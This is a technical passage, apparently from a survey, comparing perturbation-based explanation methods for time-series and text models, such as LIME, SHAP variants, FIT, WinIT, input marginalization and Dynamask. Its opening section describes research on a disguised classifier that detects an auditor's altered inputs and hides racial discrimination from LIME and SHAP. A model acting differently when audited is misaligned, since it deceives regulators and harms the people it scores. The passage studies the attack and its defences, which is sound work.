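If altered inputs are easy to recognise, someone can build a model that behaves differently on them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator test it. Their disguised classifier combines three models. A detector first decides whether a record looks real or altered. Real records go to the discriminatory model, and altered ones go to a harmless model:

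e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

The researchers trained the detector on real records and on copies altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them. One dataset, COMPAS, covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The discriminatory model labelled defendants high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise, while the harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race.

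LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and the 0.42 shifted to the invented feature. The disguise worked less often on SHAP, removing race from first place for 84% of defendants, and for only 67% when the harmless model used two invented features. Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's resistance to its summing property, which tends to spread credit over several features.

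The classifier designed to fool LIME made the same predictions as the discriminatory model on all the test data. The classifier designed to fool SHAP matched that model on 91% of COMPAS defendants but only 75% of records in a dataset about crime in US communities, where it fooled SHAP every time. This second classifier was therefore somewhat less discriminatory than the original on real records too, and SHAP's more innocent explanation of it may have been partly accurate.

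The attack depends on detecting altered records. When the detector could not tell them from real ones, both LIME and SHAP identified race as the most important feature. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. These experiments used tabular data about people or communities, but altered inputs could be easier to detect in sequences. A text classifier could check for mask tokens, and a patient monitor could check whether a whole hour of readings equals the training averages.

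Training can also hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature without a detector. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The Shapley value for sex fell to zero when computed with random draws, but the two networks' explanations remained similar with conditional replacement.

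The zero may be correct. Other features in the data can largely stand in for sex, so the second network may have stopped using that feature. The zero would be informative to an auditor who wants to know which inputs the network uses, but it would badly mislead one who wants to know whether the network still treats men and women differently.

### What the response to an impossible input is good for

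The main argument for using unrealistic inputs is that a model's response to them can be useful to know. The monitors f₁ and f₃ agree only while both sensors work. If the first sensor fails and reports zero while the second still reads 2, f₁ returns 2 and f₃ returns 22. The scores of −20 and 22 pointed to that weakness, and an explanation that scored the two monitors alike would not have shown it. Links between inputs can also change after a model goes into use, for example when a hospital buys new equipment.

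Feng and colleagues defend leave-one-out in a similar way. In one of their examples, a paragraph gives the practice sites of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Removing "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, but the model still gave the Broncos' practice site with about the same confidence. Feng and colleagues argue that the resulting low score for "Broncos", though it looks like a bad explanation, correctly exposes a fault in the model, which had not learned to become less certain when the question lost its subject. They add that leave-one-out would miss similar faults that appear only after several words are removed.

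Unrealistic inputs can also help reveal what a model computes. Nobody could tell from real records alone whether a monitor used f₁, f₃ or g, but setting the two readings to different values shows which one it used. This works well for a short formula. For a neural network, Frye and colleagues consider random combinations of records too uncontrolled to measure how the network depends on each input, because they can provoke many kinds of wild behaviour at once.

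The defence is therefore strongest when the altered input represents a fault someone has reason to expect. Zeroing one sensor is a good test of what happens when that sensor fails. Averaging over thousands of inputs in which half the readings come from other patients neither tests a particular fault nor explains an ordinary prediction.

### True to the model or true to the data

Much of this disagreement has taken place among researchers who use Shapley values. They divide over how to define u(S), the output with only the inputs in S visible. Marginal replacement draws the hidden inputs from the data without regard to the visible ones:

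u(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_hidden) ]

Conditional replacement draws them from cases that match the visible inputs:

u(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here E is an average over the draws. Papers also call the marginal version interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional one observational or on-manifold. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, which they almost never are in a sequence.

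Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal replacement in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number entered into a program. A patient's heart rate and blood pressure influence each other, but typing a different heart rate into the program leaves the blood pressure entry unchanged. To measure an entry's effect on the output, an analyst should set that entry and let the others vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. Marginal replacement does this, and it always gives a score of zero to an input that the model ignores.

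Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, but their software used marginal replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is correct and the definition is wrong, and they warn against trying to improve the software by making it more conditional. Practice now largely matches their view. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used Shapley software use the marginal version by default.

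The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add little to the argument because their design guaranteed that marginal Shapley values would perform best. They used linear models and defined the correct score for an input as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal Shapley values equal for a linear model.

Frye and colleagues favour conditional replacement because it measures the information an input carries, whether the model uses that input directly or through a substitute. They also proved that as a model approaches perfect predictions, its conditional Shapley values describe how well each input predicts the outcome. To check this, they trained a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained 1,024 more models, one for every subset of the ten. The accuracy gained from adding each drug matched the first model's conditional scores.

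The result is useful to someone studying drug use, but it also shows that conditional scores describe the data more than the model. The scores cannot distinguish two excellent models that use different inputs to make the same predictions.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional scores a catch-22. Marginal scores depend on inputs the model has learned little about. Conditional scores require a model of how the features relate, and they can change when someone adds a redundant feature.

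Adding a redundant input can change Shapley values without changing any of the model's outputs. Suppose a model multiplies two independent patient measurements, A and B, which each average zero. For a patient with A = 2 and B = 3, the output is 6, and each measurement gets a Shapley value of 3, because neither changes the average output unless the other is also known. If B is recorded twice and the copy is treated as a third input, then under conditional replacement A gets 4 and each copy of B gets 1. A now has twice the combined score of the two copies.

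This matters for sequences because the number of near-copies often depends on the sampling rate. If a monitor records heart rate every five minutes instead of every hour, conditional scores could shift between heart rate and other variables even if the model's predictions stayed the same. Marginal replacement avoids this problem when the model ignores the extra copies.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that which version of Shapley values is right depends on their use. Their first example is loan applicants who want to lower a bank model's estimate of their risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one at a time. The estimated risk fell much faster when they used marginal scores. Like the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, this test favours the marginal version by design, because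 the model is linear and each change leaves the other features unchanged. A real applicant who earned more would probably change in other ways too.

Their second case used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a linear model that uses only a few of its inputs. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also credited relevant genes that the model had left out in favour of closely related ones. But marginal scores did about as well with a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over related genes. That model took seconds to train, while preparing the conditional scores had taken six hours.

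Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which was not among the model's inputs. This result would badly mislead someone trying to find out how the model works, but it could help someone check whether a model relies on stand-ins for race or sex after its designers have removed those features.

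As a possible solution, they suggest describing the input by independent underlying factors, so that the marginal and conditional versions agree. The earlier series, in which each value is 0.9 times the last plus noise, allows this, but few real sequences have such a convenient formula. An analyst could replace the noise at one step and recompute every later value, which always gives a plausible series. The scores would then apply to the noise at each step instead of the values themselves.

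Knowing which inputs influence which allows a compromise between the marginal and conditional versions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes only those hidden inputs that the visible ones influence. Its scores match the marginal version if the inputs are related only through a common cause, and the conditional version if they influence each other. The method is attractive for sequences because an earlier reading can affect a later one but not the reverse. It can still produce impossible inputs, though. If x₁ causes x₂ in the two-sensor example, setting x₂ to 2 leaves x₁ at its usual average of zero, and the scores for f₃ are −9 and 11.

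The choice may matter less to the people who read explanations than this dispute suggests. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) gave eight versions of Shapley values to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. None of the versions improved the participants' performance compared with seeing no explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident, so an explanation can seem helpful without improving decisions. The study used tabular data and fairly simple models, and it approximated conditional replacement by favouring similar records, so it does not rule out a benefit for sequence models.

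## Replacing removed parts with likely values

With real data such as hospital records or film reviews, conditional replacement requires a second model, called a generator, to estimate which values are likely given the rest of the sequence. Every score then depends on both the generator and the model under study.

The analyst first trains the generator to predict missing parts of a sequence from the rest, which takes examples but no labels. To score an item, the analyst hides it, draws L replacements from the generator, and runs the model on each completed sequence. The average of the L outputs stands in for the output without the item:

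f(x without i) ≈ (1/L) × [ f(x with draw 1) + … + f(x with draw L) ]

In the heart-rate series 96, 104, 112, 120, 128, a good generator might replace the fourth value with 118, 119 and 122 in three separate samples. All three continue the rise, so none of the monitor's inputs contains a stopped heart or a break in the trend.

### FIT: which new measurement moved the prediction

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, for models that update their prediction at every step. When a patient's estimated risk jumps between one hour and the next, FIT scores each new measurement by how much of the jump it can account for alone:

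score = KL(p_now ‖ p_before) − KL(p_now ‖ p_partial)

Here p_now is the current prediction, p_before is the prediction one step earlier, and p_partial is the prediction when the scored measurement is the only new information. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a yes-or-no outcome with probabilities p and q, it is

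KL(p ‖ q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Unlike leave-one-out, FIT keeps the scored measurement and replaces the others. Its generator uses past measurements to estimate a joint Gaussian distribution over all current measurements, including their correlations. FIT fixes the scored measurement at its true value, samples the others from the distribution conditional on that value, and averages the model's outputs to get p_partial.

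Suppose a patient's risk rises from 0.20 to 0.60 in an hour. The first KL term is then 0.38 for every measurement. The predictions in the table are invented.

| Measurement kept | Prediction with the others sampled | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.50 | 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36 |
| Temperature | 0.20 | 0.38 − 0.38 = 0 |
| Oxygen level | 0.10 | 0.38 − 0.75 = −0.37 |

The new heart rate accounts for most of the rise in risk, and the temperature accounts for none. The oxygen level on its own would have lowered the risk, so its score is negative.

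FIT gives redundant measurements nearly full credit each, while leave-one-out can miss them. But FIT can miss measurements that matter only in combination. Suppose the predicted risk rises only when a fast heart rate coincides with low blood pressure. If FIT keeps one and samples an ordinary value for the other, the prediction stays at its earlier level, so both score about zero. FIT can also score several measurements as a group, which solves this if the analyst knows which ones to group.

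### FIT on simulated series

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on three simulated datasets where they could define the correct answer. One was the Spike data, the trending series in which the label changes as soon as one variable spikes. On this dataset, FIT scored 0.866 on the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC, maximum 1), while plain resampling, which draws randomly from a variable's real values, scored 0.932.

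A method with more realistic inputs therefore did slightly worse. The three variables in these data are unrelated, so random draws cannot break any link between them. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, repeated the experiment and got an AUPRC of 0.803 for FIT and 0.944 for plain resampling. When they ranked the scores within each series, the correct spike had an average rank of 1.02 with FIT and 1.01 with resampling, so both methods nearly always put it first. FIT's AUPRC is probably lower because its scores are hard to compare between series, which matters little to someone explaining a prediction for one patient.

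FIT did much better on the other two datasets. In the State data, the series switches between two hidden conditions, and a different variable determines the label in each. FIT's AUPRC was 0.171, compared with 0.025 for plain resampling and 0.041 for the next-best method. On the Switch data, which are similar but have more complicated dynamics, FIT scored 0.159, compared with 0.048 for resampling.

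These margins are weaker evidence for conditional replacement than they look. In the State data, the label depends on the relevant variable at every step, but the answer key marks that variable as important only when a switch occurs. A method that gives it a high score at every step is therefore penalized for reporting a real dependence. FIT subtracts the previous prediction, which suits an answer key that marks changes. FIT also differs from plain resampling in both its formula and its replacement rule, so the comparison cannot show which difference helped.

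FIT had mixed results on intensive-care records. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring observations per patient and measured how much worse the model became at ranking patients by risk. Removing the observations FIT scored highest caused the largest drop for a model predicting death, but several older methods, including one that replaces values with uniform random draws, caused larger drops than FIT for a model predicting treatments such as ventilation.

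### WinIT: effects that arrive late

FIT assigns importance to a measurement only if the prediction changes when that measurement arrives. Leung and colleagues showed this limitation by changing the Spike data so that the label switched two steps after the spike. FIT's AUPRC fell from 0.803 to 0.002. The prediction does not change when the spike arrives, so FIT assigns the spike no importance, and when the prediction does change, FIT attributes the change to newer measurements.

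Their own method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), looks back over a window. Let E(a, b) be the change in the prediction at step b when the generator replaces one variable's readings from step a to step b. The score of reading a for that prediction is

E(a, b) − E(a + 1, b)

When a and b are the same step, the score is E(a, a). WinIT then averages the scores over the predictions made within N steps, starting at a.

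Suppose a spike at step 10 changes the prediction at step 12. Replacing readings 10 to 12 removes the spike and changes the prediction by, say, 0.9. Replacing only 11 and 12 leaves the spike in place and does not change the prediction, so reading 10 scores 0.9. Reading 9 scores zero, because replacing readings 9 to 12 has the same effect as replacing 10 to 12.

The subtraction also deals with redundancy. In a slowly changing series, hiding reading 10 alone would have little effect, since readings 11 and 12 contain much the same information. WinIT hides the later readings too and scores each reading by what it adds to the ones before it. For a given prediction, the scores over the window sum to the effect of hiding the whole window, because the terms in between cancel. This is equivalent to revealing the readings in one order, from earliest to latest, whereas a Shapley value averages over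 all orders.

WinIT scored 0.996 on the delayed spikes. On the State data it scored 0.26, and FIT scored 0.23 in the same experiment. The window has to be long enough to reach back to the cause. With a two-step delay, performance rose until the window covered three steps and then levelled off.

WinIT's generator predicts a variable's missing stretch only from earlier data, though it could also use the other variables' values during that stretch, which the model still sees. If blood pressure collapses while the heart rate is hidden, the generator fills in the heart rate without accounting for the drop. This creates the mismatched vital signs that conditional replacement is supposed to prevent.

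### Filling the gap in a sentence

For text, BERT is a ready-made generator because it has already learned to fill blanks. Kim and colleagues used it in a method they called input marginalization. They masked a word, had BERT assign a probability to every possible replacement w, and averaged the classifier's outputs with those probabilities as weights:

average_i = Σ over w of P(w | rest of the sentence) × f(x with w at position i)

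The score compares this average with the original output on a logarithmic scale:

score_i = log₂ odds(f(x)) − log₂ odds(average_i), where odds(p) = p / (1 − p)

In the earlier example "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with padding would give it a score of 2.5 on this scale. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.979 to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so it lowers the average over BERT's replacements by about 0.001. If the other likely replacements change the probability as little as "a" did, the comma scores less than 0.1.

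Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed nearly the same method in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, using the plain difference f(x) − average_i. They imagine a classifier that correctly calls "It's a masterpiece." positive but calls any ungrammatical sentence negative. For this classifier, deleting almost any word from a positive review would cause a large drop, while deletions from a negative review would cause none, whatever the words meant. Replacing "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure" keeps the sentence grammatical and tests the effect of the word's meaning.

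They proposed a second score, the standard deviation of the outputs across the replacements. It measures how much the classifier's output could vary with the word in that position, regardless of the original word.

Replacing words and deleting them can give very different explanations. The correlation between Harbecke and Alt's scores and deletion scores averaged 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation on the grammar task makes sense because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is what the classifier is trained to detect. But we can't tell from a low correlation which explanation is better, and Harbecke and Alt did not claim that we could.

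### The re-test of input marginalization

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization beat older replacement rules, but in their main test they also used BERT to fill the gaps left by removed words, which favoured their method. Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with simply deleting one word at a time, using BERT classifiers on three datasets: film reviews, pairs of sentences, and long passages with questions.

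One of their tests was remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They deleted the highest-scoring words from every film review, trained new classifiers on the remaining text, and measured accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation, because it means the deleted words were more useful for classifying the reviews.

| Share of words deleted | Scores from plain deletion | Scores from input marginalization | Random words |
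|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |

With nothing deleted, accuracy was 92.6%. Both methods clearly find words that matter. The only statistically significant difference between them is in the first row, where plain deletion did better. When BERT filled the gaps in the retraining data, no difference was significant.

Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked as important. Plain deletion matched the marked words better than input marginalization did on all three datasets, by a measure that combines precision and recall. The gap was largest on the long passages, where deletion picked out 29% of the marked words and input marginalization 6%. Human highlights are an imperfect standard, since a classifier may not use the words that people would. In the long passages, people had marked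 whole sentences, so even a perfect explanation would leave out many marked words that are unnecessary. Still, more realistic replacement did not improve the explanations in either test.

One classifier compared "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with "A group of people prepare cars for racing". The words "hot", "air" and "balloons" all scored close to zero, even though the balloons are what make the sentences contradict each other. Pham and colleagues then gave the classifier's last layer random weights three times, which should have changed what the words contributed, but the scores for these three words stayed near zero each time.

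Scores for other words changed more. On film reviews, randomizing the classifier's last layer changed the sign of 62% of the input-marginalization scores, compared with 71% for plain deletion. Input-marginalization scores therefore do depend on the classifier, except where the generator can easily predict the removed word.

### Why predictable items score near zero

BERT gave "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997 in that sentence, so almost all of the "replacements" were the original word. Let q be the likelihood of the original word and m the classifier's average output with the other candidates. The average is then q·f(x) + (1 − q)·m, and the plain difference is

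f(x) − average = (1 − q) × (f(x) − m)

Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the score for "hot" cannot exceed 0.0003 with any classifier. Low limits like this are common because BERT's top prediction was often the original word. This happened for 49% of words in the film reviews and 65% in the long passages, and these correct predictions had an average likelihood of more than 0.8.

From that average, Pham and colleagues derive a typical upper limit of 0.19 on a predictable word's score. The limit applies to the plain difference that Harbecke and Alt use, but not strictly to the log-odds in input marginalization, which can magnify small changes near certainty. If f(x) is 0.999, q is 0.81 and m is 0.5, the plain score is 0.09 but the log-odds score is 6.7. For a word as predictable as "hot", both scores are usually tiny.

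The same thing happens with measurements. In the earlier series, each value was 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, and a point and both its neighbours equalled 4. Let the model be f(x) = x_t, so that it returns the middle value and uses nothing else. Replacing that value with zero gives a score of 4. Conditional replacement draws values centred on 3.98, so the score is

4 − 3.98 ≈ 0.02

The only input the model uses looks irrelevant because the score measures how far a value departs from what the rest of the series implies. If the middle value were 6, the neighbours would no longer predict it, and its score would be about 2.

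This is a reasonable measure of information, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which sensor the model depends on. Shapley values reduce the problem by also scoring an item when its neighbours are hidden. The drawback is that they share credit among correlated inputs.

Leaving the original word out of the average would not solve the problem. The other candidates for "hot" have a combined likelihood of 0.0003, and the most likely of them is "compressed", so the classifier's input would mention compressed air balloons. Pham and colleagues point out that this brings back the unrealistic text the method was meant to avoid.

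Hiding a larger block works better. In the series of 4s, hiding 11 consecutive readings instead of one moves the expected middle value down to 3.3, and hiding 23 moves it to 2.1. For the same model, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.7 and then to 1.9. Pham and colleagues likewise suggest using input marginalization on phrases. However, the score then applies to the whole block, so the analyst learns less about which part of the block affected the model's output.

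### Why LIME gained from realistic replacement

Pham and colleagues found that filling gaps with likely words helped when they removed many words at once. They modified LIME to fill the gaps in each copy with the words BERT predicted as most likely, then repeated the retraining test on film reviews. As before, lower accuracy in this test indicates a better explanation.

| Share of words deleted | Ordinary LIME | LIME with BERT |
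|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

These figures come from the version of the test that deletes words without filling the gaps, which if anything should favour ordinary LIME. BERT's advantage also held when the test used BERT to fill the gaps. However, agreement with human highlights fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557 on the combined measure, and training BERT further on film reviews did not help.

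The difference between replacing one word and replacing many has two likely causes. The first is that LIME's copies, with half their words missing, leave far more for a generator to fix. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points across the three datasets, whereas LIME's copies lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of that larger drop comes from losing real evidence.

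The second is how easily the generator can guess the removed words. When only one word is missing, BERT can use the rest of the sentence and often restores the original, which erases that word's score. It has much less context when half the words are missing. For example, "hot" is easy to guess before "air balloons" but much harder before two blanks. LIME also hides each word in hundreds of copies of the sentence, along with different neighbours, so BERT has many chances to replace it with a different word.

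A generator helps most when an explanation removes a lot of the input, and it can do harm when an explanation removes one predictable item. The results for time series fit this pattern. WinIT hides a stretch of readings at a time, and it found delayed spikes that single-step methods missed.

### Generators for language models and images

A language model that writes text needs scores for every token it produces. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, developed a method that needs only the model's output probabilities. It repeatedly picks 30% of the tokens in the context at random, replaces them with guesses from RoBERTa, and records how far the probability of the next token falls. If the fall is Δ, each replaced token's running total goes up by

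ln( (1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ) )

and each token left in place goes down by the same amount. The process stops when the model can lose the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still rank the right next token among its top three. A last step converts the totals into positive scores that sum to 1, so ReAGent cannot show that a token counted against the output.

One test prompt mentioned arriving in Tennessee, included a digression about a phone call, and ended with the writer staying in a favourite city, which the model continued with "Nashville". ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city" and low scores to the digression, whereas a gradient-based method also gave weight to the digression. Across six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, ReAGent outscored seven other methods in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons.

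That success is not clear evidence for realistic replacement. Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, and wrote that the alternatives performed poorly. But random tokens did better than RoBERTa's guesses for all six models on their measure of how much the output changes when high-scoring tokens lose information. Random tokens also did better for four of the six models on the companion measure, which keeps the high-scoring tokens.

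RoBERTa's clear advantage was speed. It needed 108 to 364 steps on average, depending on the model, while random tokens needed 3,000 to 5,000. The process probably runs longer with random tokens because they disrupt the text so badly that the model seldom predicts the right next token. The extra steps also gave the random version many more altered copies to average over, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to RoBERTa.

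Image researchers have gone further and let the generator change the whole input. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) modifies LIME in this way. One version encodes a photograph as a list of numbers, moves that list part of the way toward a random one, and decodes the result into a new, realistic photograph. Features that belong together change together, even if they are far apart in the picture. Because parts are no longer simply present or absent, POMELO records how much each part changed and fits LIME's linear model to those amounts.

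Ademi and colleagues want the altered inputs to be realistic, varied, and close to the original, but these aims conflict. A generator that always returned the original would be perfectly realistic and close, but useless because its outputs would not vary. BERT does roughly this with "hot air balloons". Ademi and colleagues report that their generators beat LIME's usual replacement rules and produce explanations closer to human intuition.

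The approach is appealing for sequences, where a change in one reading should often change many others, but the experiments used only images. It would also still have a familiar problem on sequences, because if two readings always change together, a linear fit cannot show which one the model used. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together, but consider this desirable because it reveals spurious features the model has learned to rely on.

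### Cost and errors

All these methods need many more runs than leave-one-out. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so full input marginalization of a 20-word sentence would take about 610,000 runs of the classifier. Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001, which left 791 per word on average and barely changed the scores. Raising the cutoff to 0.001 left 33, and the correlation with the full calculation was still 0.993. Pham and colleagues used ten candidates per word.

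Time series can require more computation. In the intensive-care experiment by Leung and colleagues, each patient had 28 variables over 48 hours. With a ten-hour window and only three draws per gap, WinIT needs about 36,500 altered records to explain one patient's predictions. ReAGent has to start again for each generated token, so at 250 steps and the recommended three repeats, a 100-token answer would require 75,000 altered copies of the text.

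A poor generator is a more serious problem than a slow one because its errors distort the scores. In the series of 4s, suppose the generator has learned that each value is 0.7 times the previous one instead of 0.9 times. It then predicts a middle value of 3.76, which looks ordinary but raises the score from 0.02 to 0.24, about eleven times what it should be.

Kim and colleagues found that the generator affected word scores in film reviews. With standard BERT, "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 as evidence for a positive classification, which is odd for neutral words. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. They attribute this to a more accurate generator, and they may be right. But the extra training also makes "film" easier to predict in a film review, and a predictable word's score falls whether or not the classifier uses it. The lower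 scores alone therefore don't show whether the training corrected an error or hid the classifier's reliance on these words.

A fluent generator can still miss what matters for the task. Harbecke and Alt warn that a language model may produce text that is grammatical but makes no sense in context, and sometimes text that is not even grammatical. Ademi and colleagues note that their generators need the model's training data or similar data, which an outside auditor may not have.

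In time series, the generator also has to condition on enough of the record. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* found that FIT and WinIT gave a score of zero to an earlier reading that the model used, but it still treats such methods as the best starting point. It recommends generators that condition on all the remaining inputs. For the 28 variables above, that means conditioning on 1,343 other values for each one replaced, so the paper suggests using only the few that carry all the relevant information about the missing value. Those few must themselves be estimated. For the reading in the series of 4s, they would be its two neighbours, which already predict it almost perfectly.

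## Learning what to hide and what to put in its place

A generator can supply plausible replacements, but an explanation method also needs a way to choose which items to hide together. Leave-one-out hides one item, WinIT hides a window, and LIME hides a random selection. Mask methods attach an adjustable number to every reading and tune all the numbers at once to search for a small part of the series that is enough to preserve the model's prediction.

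### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar call their method Dynamask. It gives each reading x a mask value m between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the reading alone, and lower values fade it toward μ, the average of the readings around it:

altered reading = m·x + (1 − m)·μ

The software runs the model on the altered series and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to reduce a loss with three parts:

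loss = error + λ_a·area + λ_c·smoothness

The error measures how far the prediction has moved from the original. The area term keeps the mask small. The user chooses a share of readings to keep, say a quarter. The software then sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that is three-quarters zeros and one-quarter ones. For four readings with mask values 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the sorted list is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the squared differences sum to 0.06. The smoothness term adds up the jumps between neighbouring mask values. It is 4 for a mask of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 but 2 for 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, so minimising it favours unbroken stretches. The constants λ_a and λ_c set the weights of the area and smoothness terms. Dynamask can also try increasing shares and stop at the first one that keeps the error below a chosen threshold.

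The final mask values are the importance scores. They show which readings the search kept, but not how much the output would change without them. They also handle redundancy differently from leave-one-out. If two sensors always agree, a small mask keeps one and hides the other, and the choice may be arbitrary.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared methods on the State data, where the relevant variable depends on a hidden condition. Their answer key marks the relevant variable at every step, which makes it fairer than the key in the FIT experiments. Dynamask had an AUPRC of 0.85 and integrated gradients 0.79, while no other method, including FIT, exceeded 0.70. Dynamask marked 32% of readings as important, close to the true share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87%.

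Searching for a mask can make the problem of unrealistic inputs worse. Leave-one-out uses whatever altered input its rule produces, but a search tries many and keeps one that gives the desired output. A search for the smallest sufficient input will favour fragments like the one-word question "did" from Feng and colleagues, because they score very well on the loss. Dynamask also needs gradients from inside the model, so someone who can only run the model cannot use it.

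Blurring causes a different error. It leaves a steady rise in the readings unchanged, so Dynamask can blur the middle of the rise without changing the model's input. Dynamask will then mark those readings as unimportant.

### Learning the replacement values

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* illustrates a problem with blurring through a series of several equal spikes followed by a larger one. Probably only the last spike matters. But blurring one of the smaller spikes alters the series so much that the model's output may change, making that spike look important. A better replacement would be another spike of the same size, which a local average cannot produce.

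The paper's method, which later work calls Extrmask, therefore replaces the average μ with the output of a neural network, NN(x), that reads the whole series. It trains the network and the mask together:

loss = λ₁·Σ|m| + λ₂·Σ|NN(x)| + change in prediction

The middle term penalizes the size of the replacements, which discourages the network from copying the original series. Without it, the network could copy the series, and the mask could then hide everything without changing the prediction or incurring a penalty.

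The penalty also pulls replacements toward zero, so the network produces a regular spike only if the prediction would otherwise change. The loss does not require the altered series to be realistic. On data generated like the State data, Extrmask scored 0.885 for precision and 0.781 for recall, while Dynamask scored 0.711 and 0.763. Each score is an area under a curve, with a maximum of 1. The gain shows that learned replacements can help find the right readings, but the scores do not measure whether the altered series were more plausible.

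Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, argue that both blurred and learned replacements stay too close to the original and leak information about its class. Zeros and averages avoid this, but they give the series a shape that no class has. Their method, ContraLSP, trains a network to write replacements that resemble those for contrasting samples. It sorts the replacements for all samples into two groups by similarity, without using labels, and gives each replacement the loss

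max(0, distance to the other group − distance to its own group − 1) + size of the replacement

ContraLSP also pushes mask values toward 0 or 1 and learns a trend function to keep the mask smooth.

Both groups in this formula consist of other replacements, so no term compares a replacement with a real series. Even if each replacement were realistic, joining it to the kept part could create a record that fits neither class. Contrasting values also change what the mask means, because they can add evidence against the prediction, as when "dull" is sampled in place of "wonderful". The mask must then keep enough of the original to outweigh that evidence, which is a stricter requirement than preserving the prediction when the rest is blurred.

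Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the setup. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, reran them on simulated data. On the Switch data, ContraLSP had better recall than Extrmask (0.851 against 0.745) and nearly the same precision. On the State data, Extrmask's recall was 0.012, compared with 0.781 in the original Extrmask paper.

### From a surrogate to a generated series

If a classifier handles altered series badly, one option is to train a second model that handles them well. TimeX, a method from 2023, trains a copy of the classifier, called a surrogate, to give the same output on a masked series as the original gives on the full one. Random noise replaces the hidden readings. TimeX then uses the surrogate to determine which parts of the series are enough to reproduce the original classifier's output.

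Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeX++*, object that the surrogate can learn to predict from which parts of the input are visible, a problem they call the signaling issue. Suppose the mask keeps the first hour for patients the classifier considers high-risk and the last hour for everyone else. The surrogate can learn that a visible first hour means high risk and match the classifier perfectly, even if neither hour mattered to the original prediction. Building the surrogate also requires access to the classifier's structure and parameters.

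Their own method, TimeX++, goes back to the original classifier and changes what it receives. A generator takes the original series and the mask and writes a complete new series around the kept part. In August 2026, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extended TimeX++ to label-flipping counterfactuals and gave both uses the same overall loss:

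loss = L_LC + α·(L_compact + λ_con·L_con) + β·(L_KL + L_bound)

| Term | What it penalizes when scoring importance |
|---|---|
| L_LC | A difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and generated series |
| L_compact | Keep-probabilities that differ from a preset value r |
| L_con | Jumps in keep-probability from one step to the next |
| L_KL | A difference between the distributions of generated and real series |
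| L_bound | Squared distance from a reference that has the kept readings and random noise elsewhere |

A reading's keep-probability π is the chance that the mask keeps it, and serves as its importance score. The compactness term is

L_compact = Σ [ π·ln(π/r) + (1 − π)·ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)) ]

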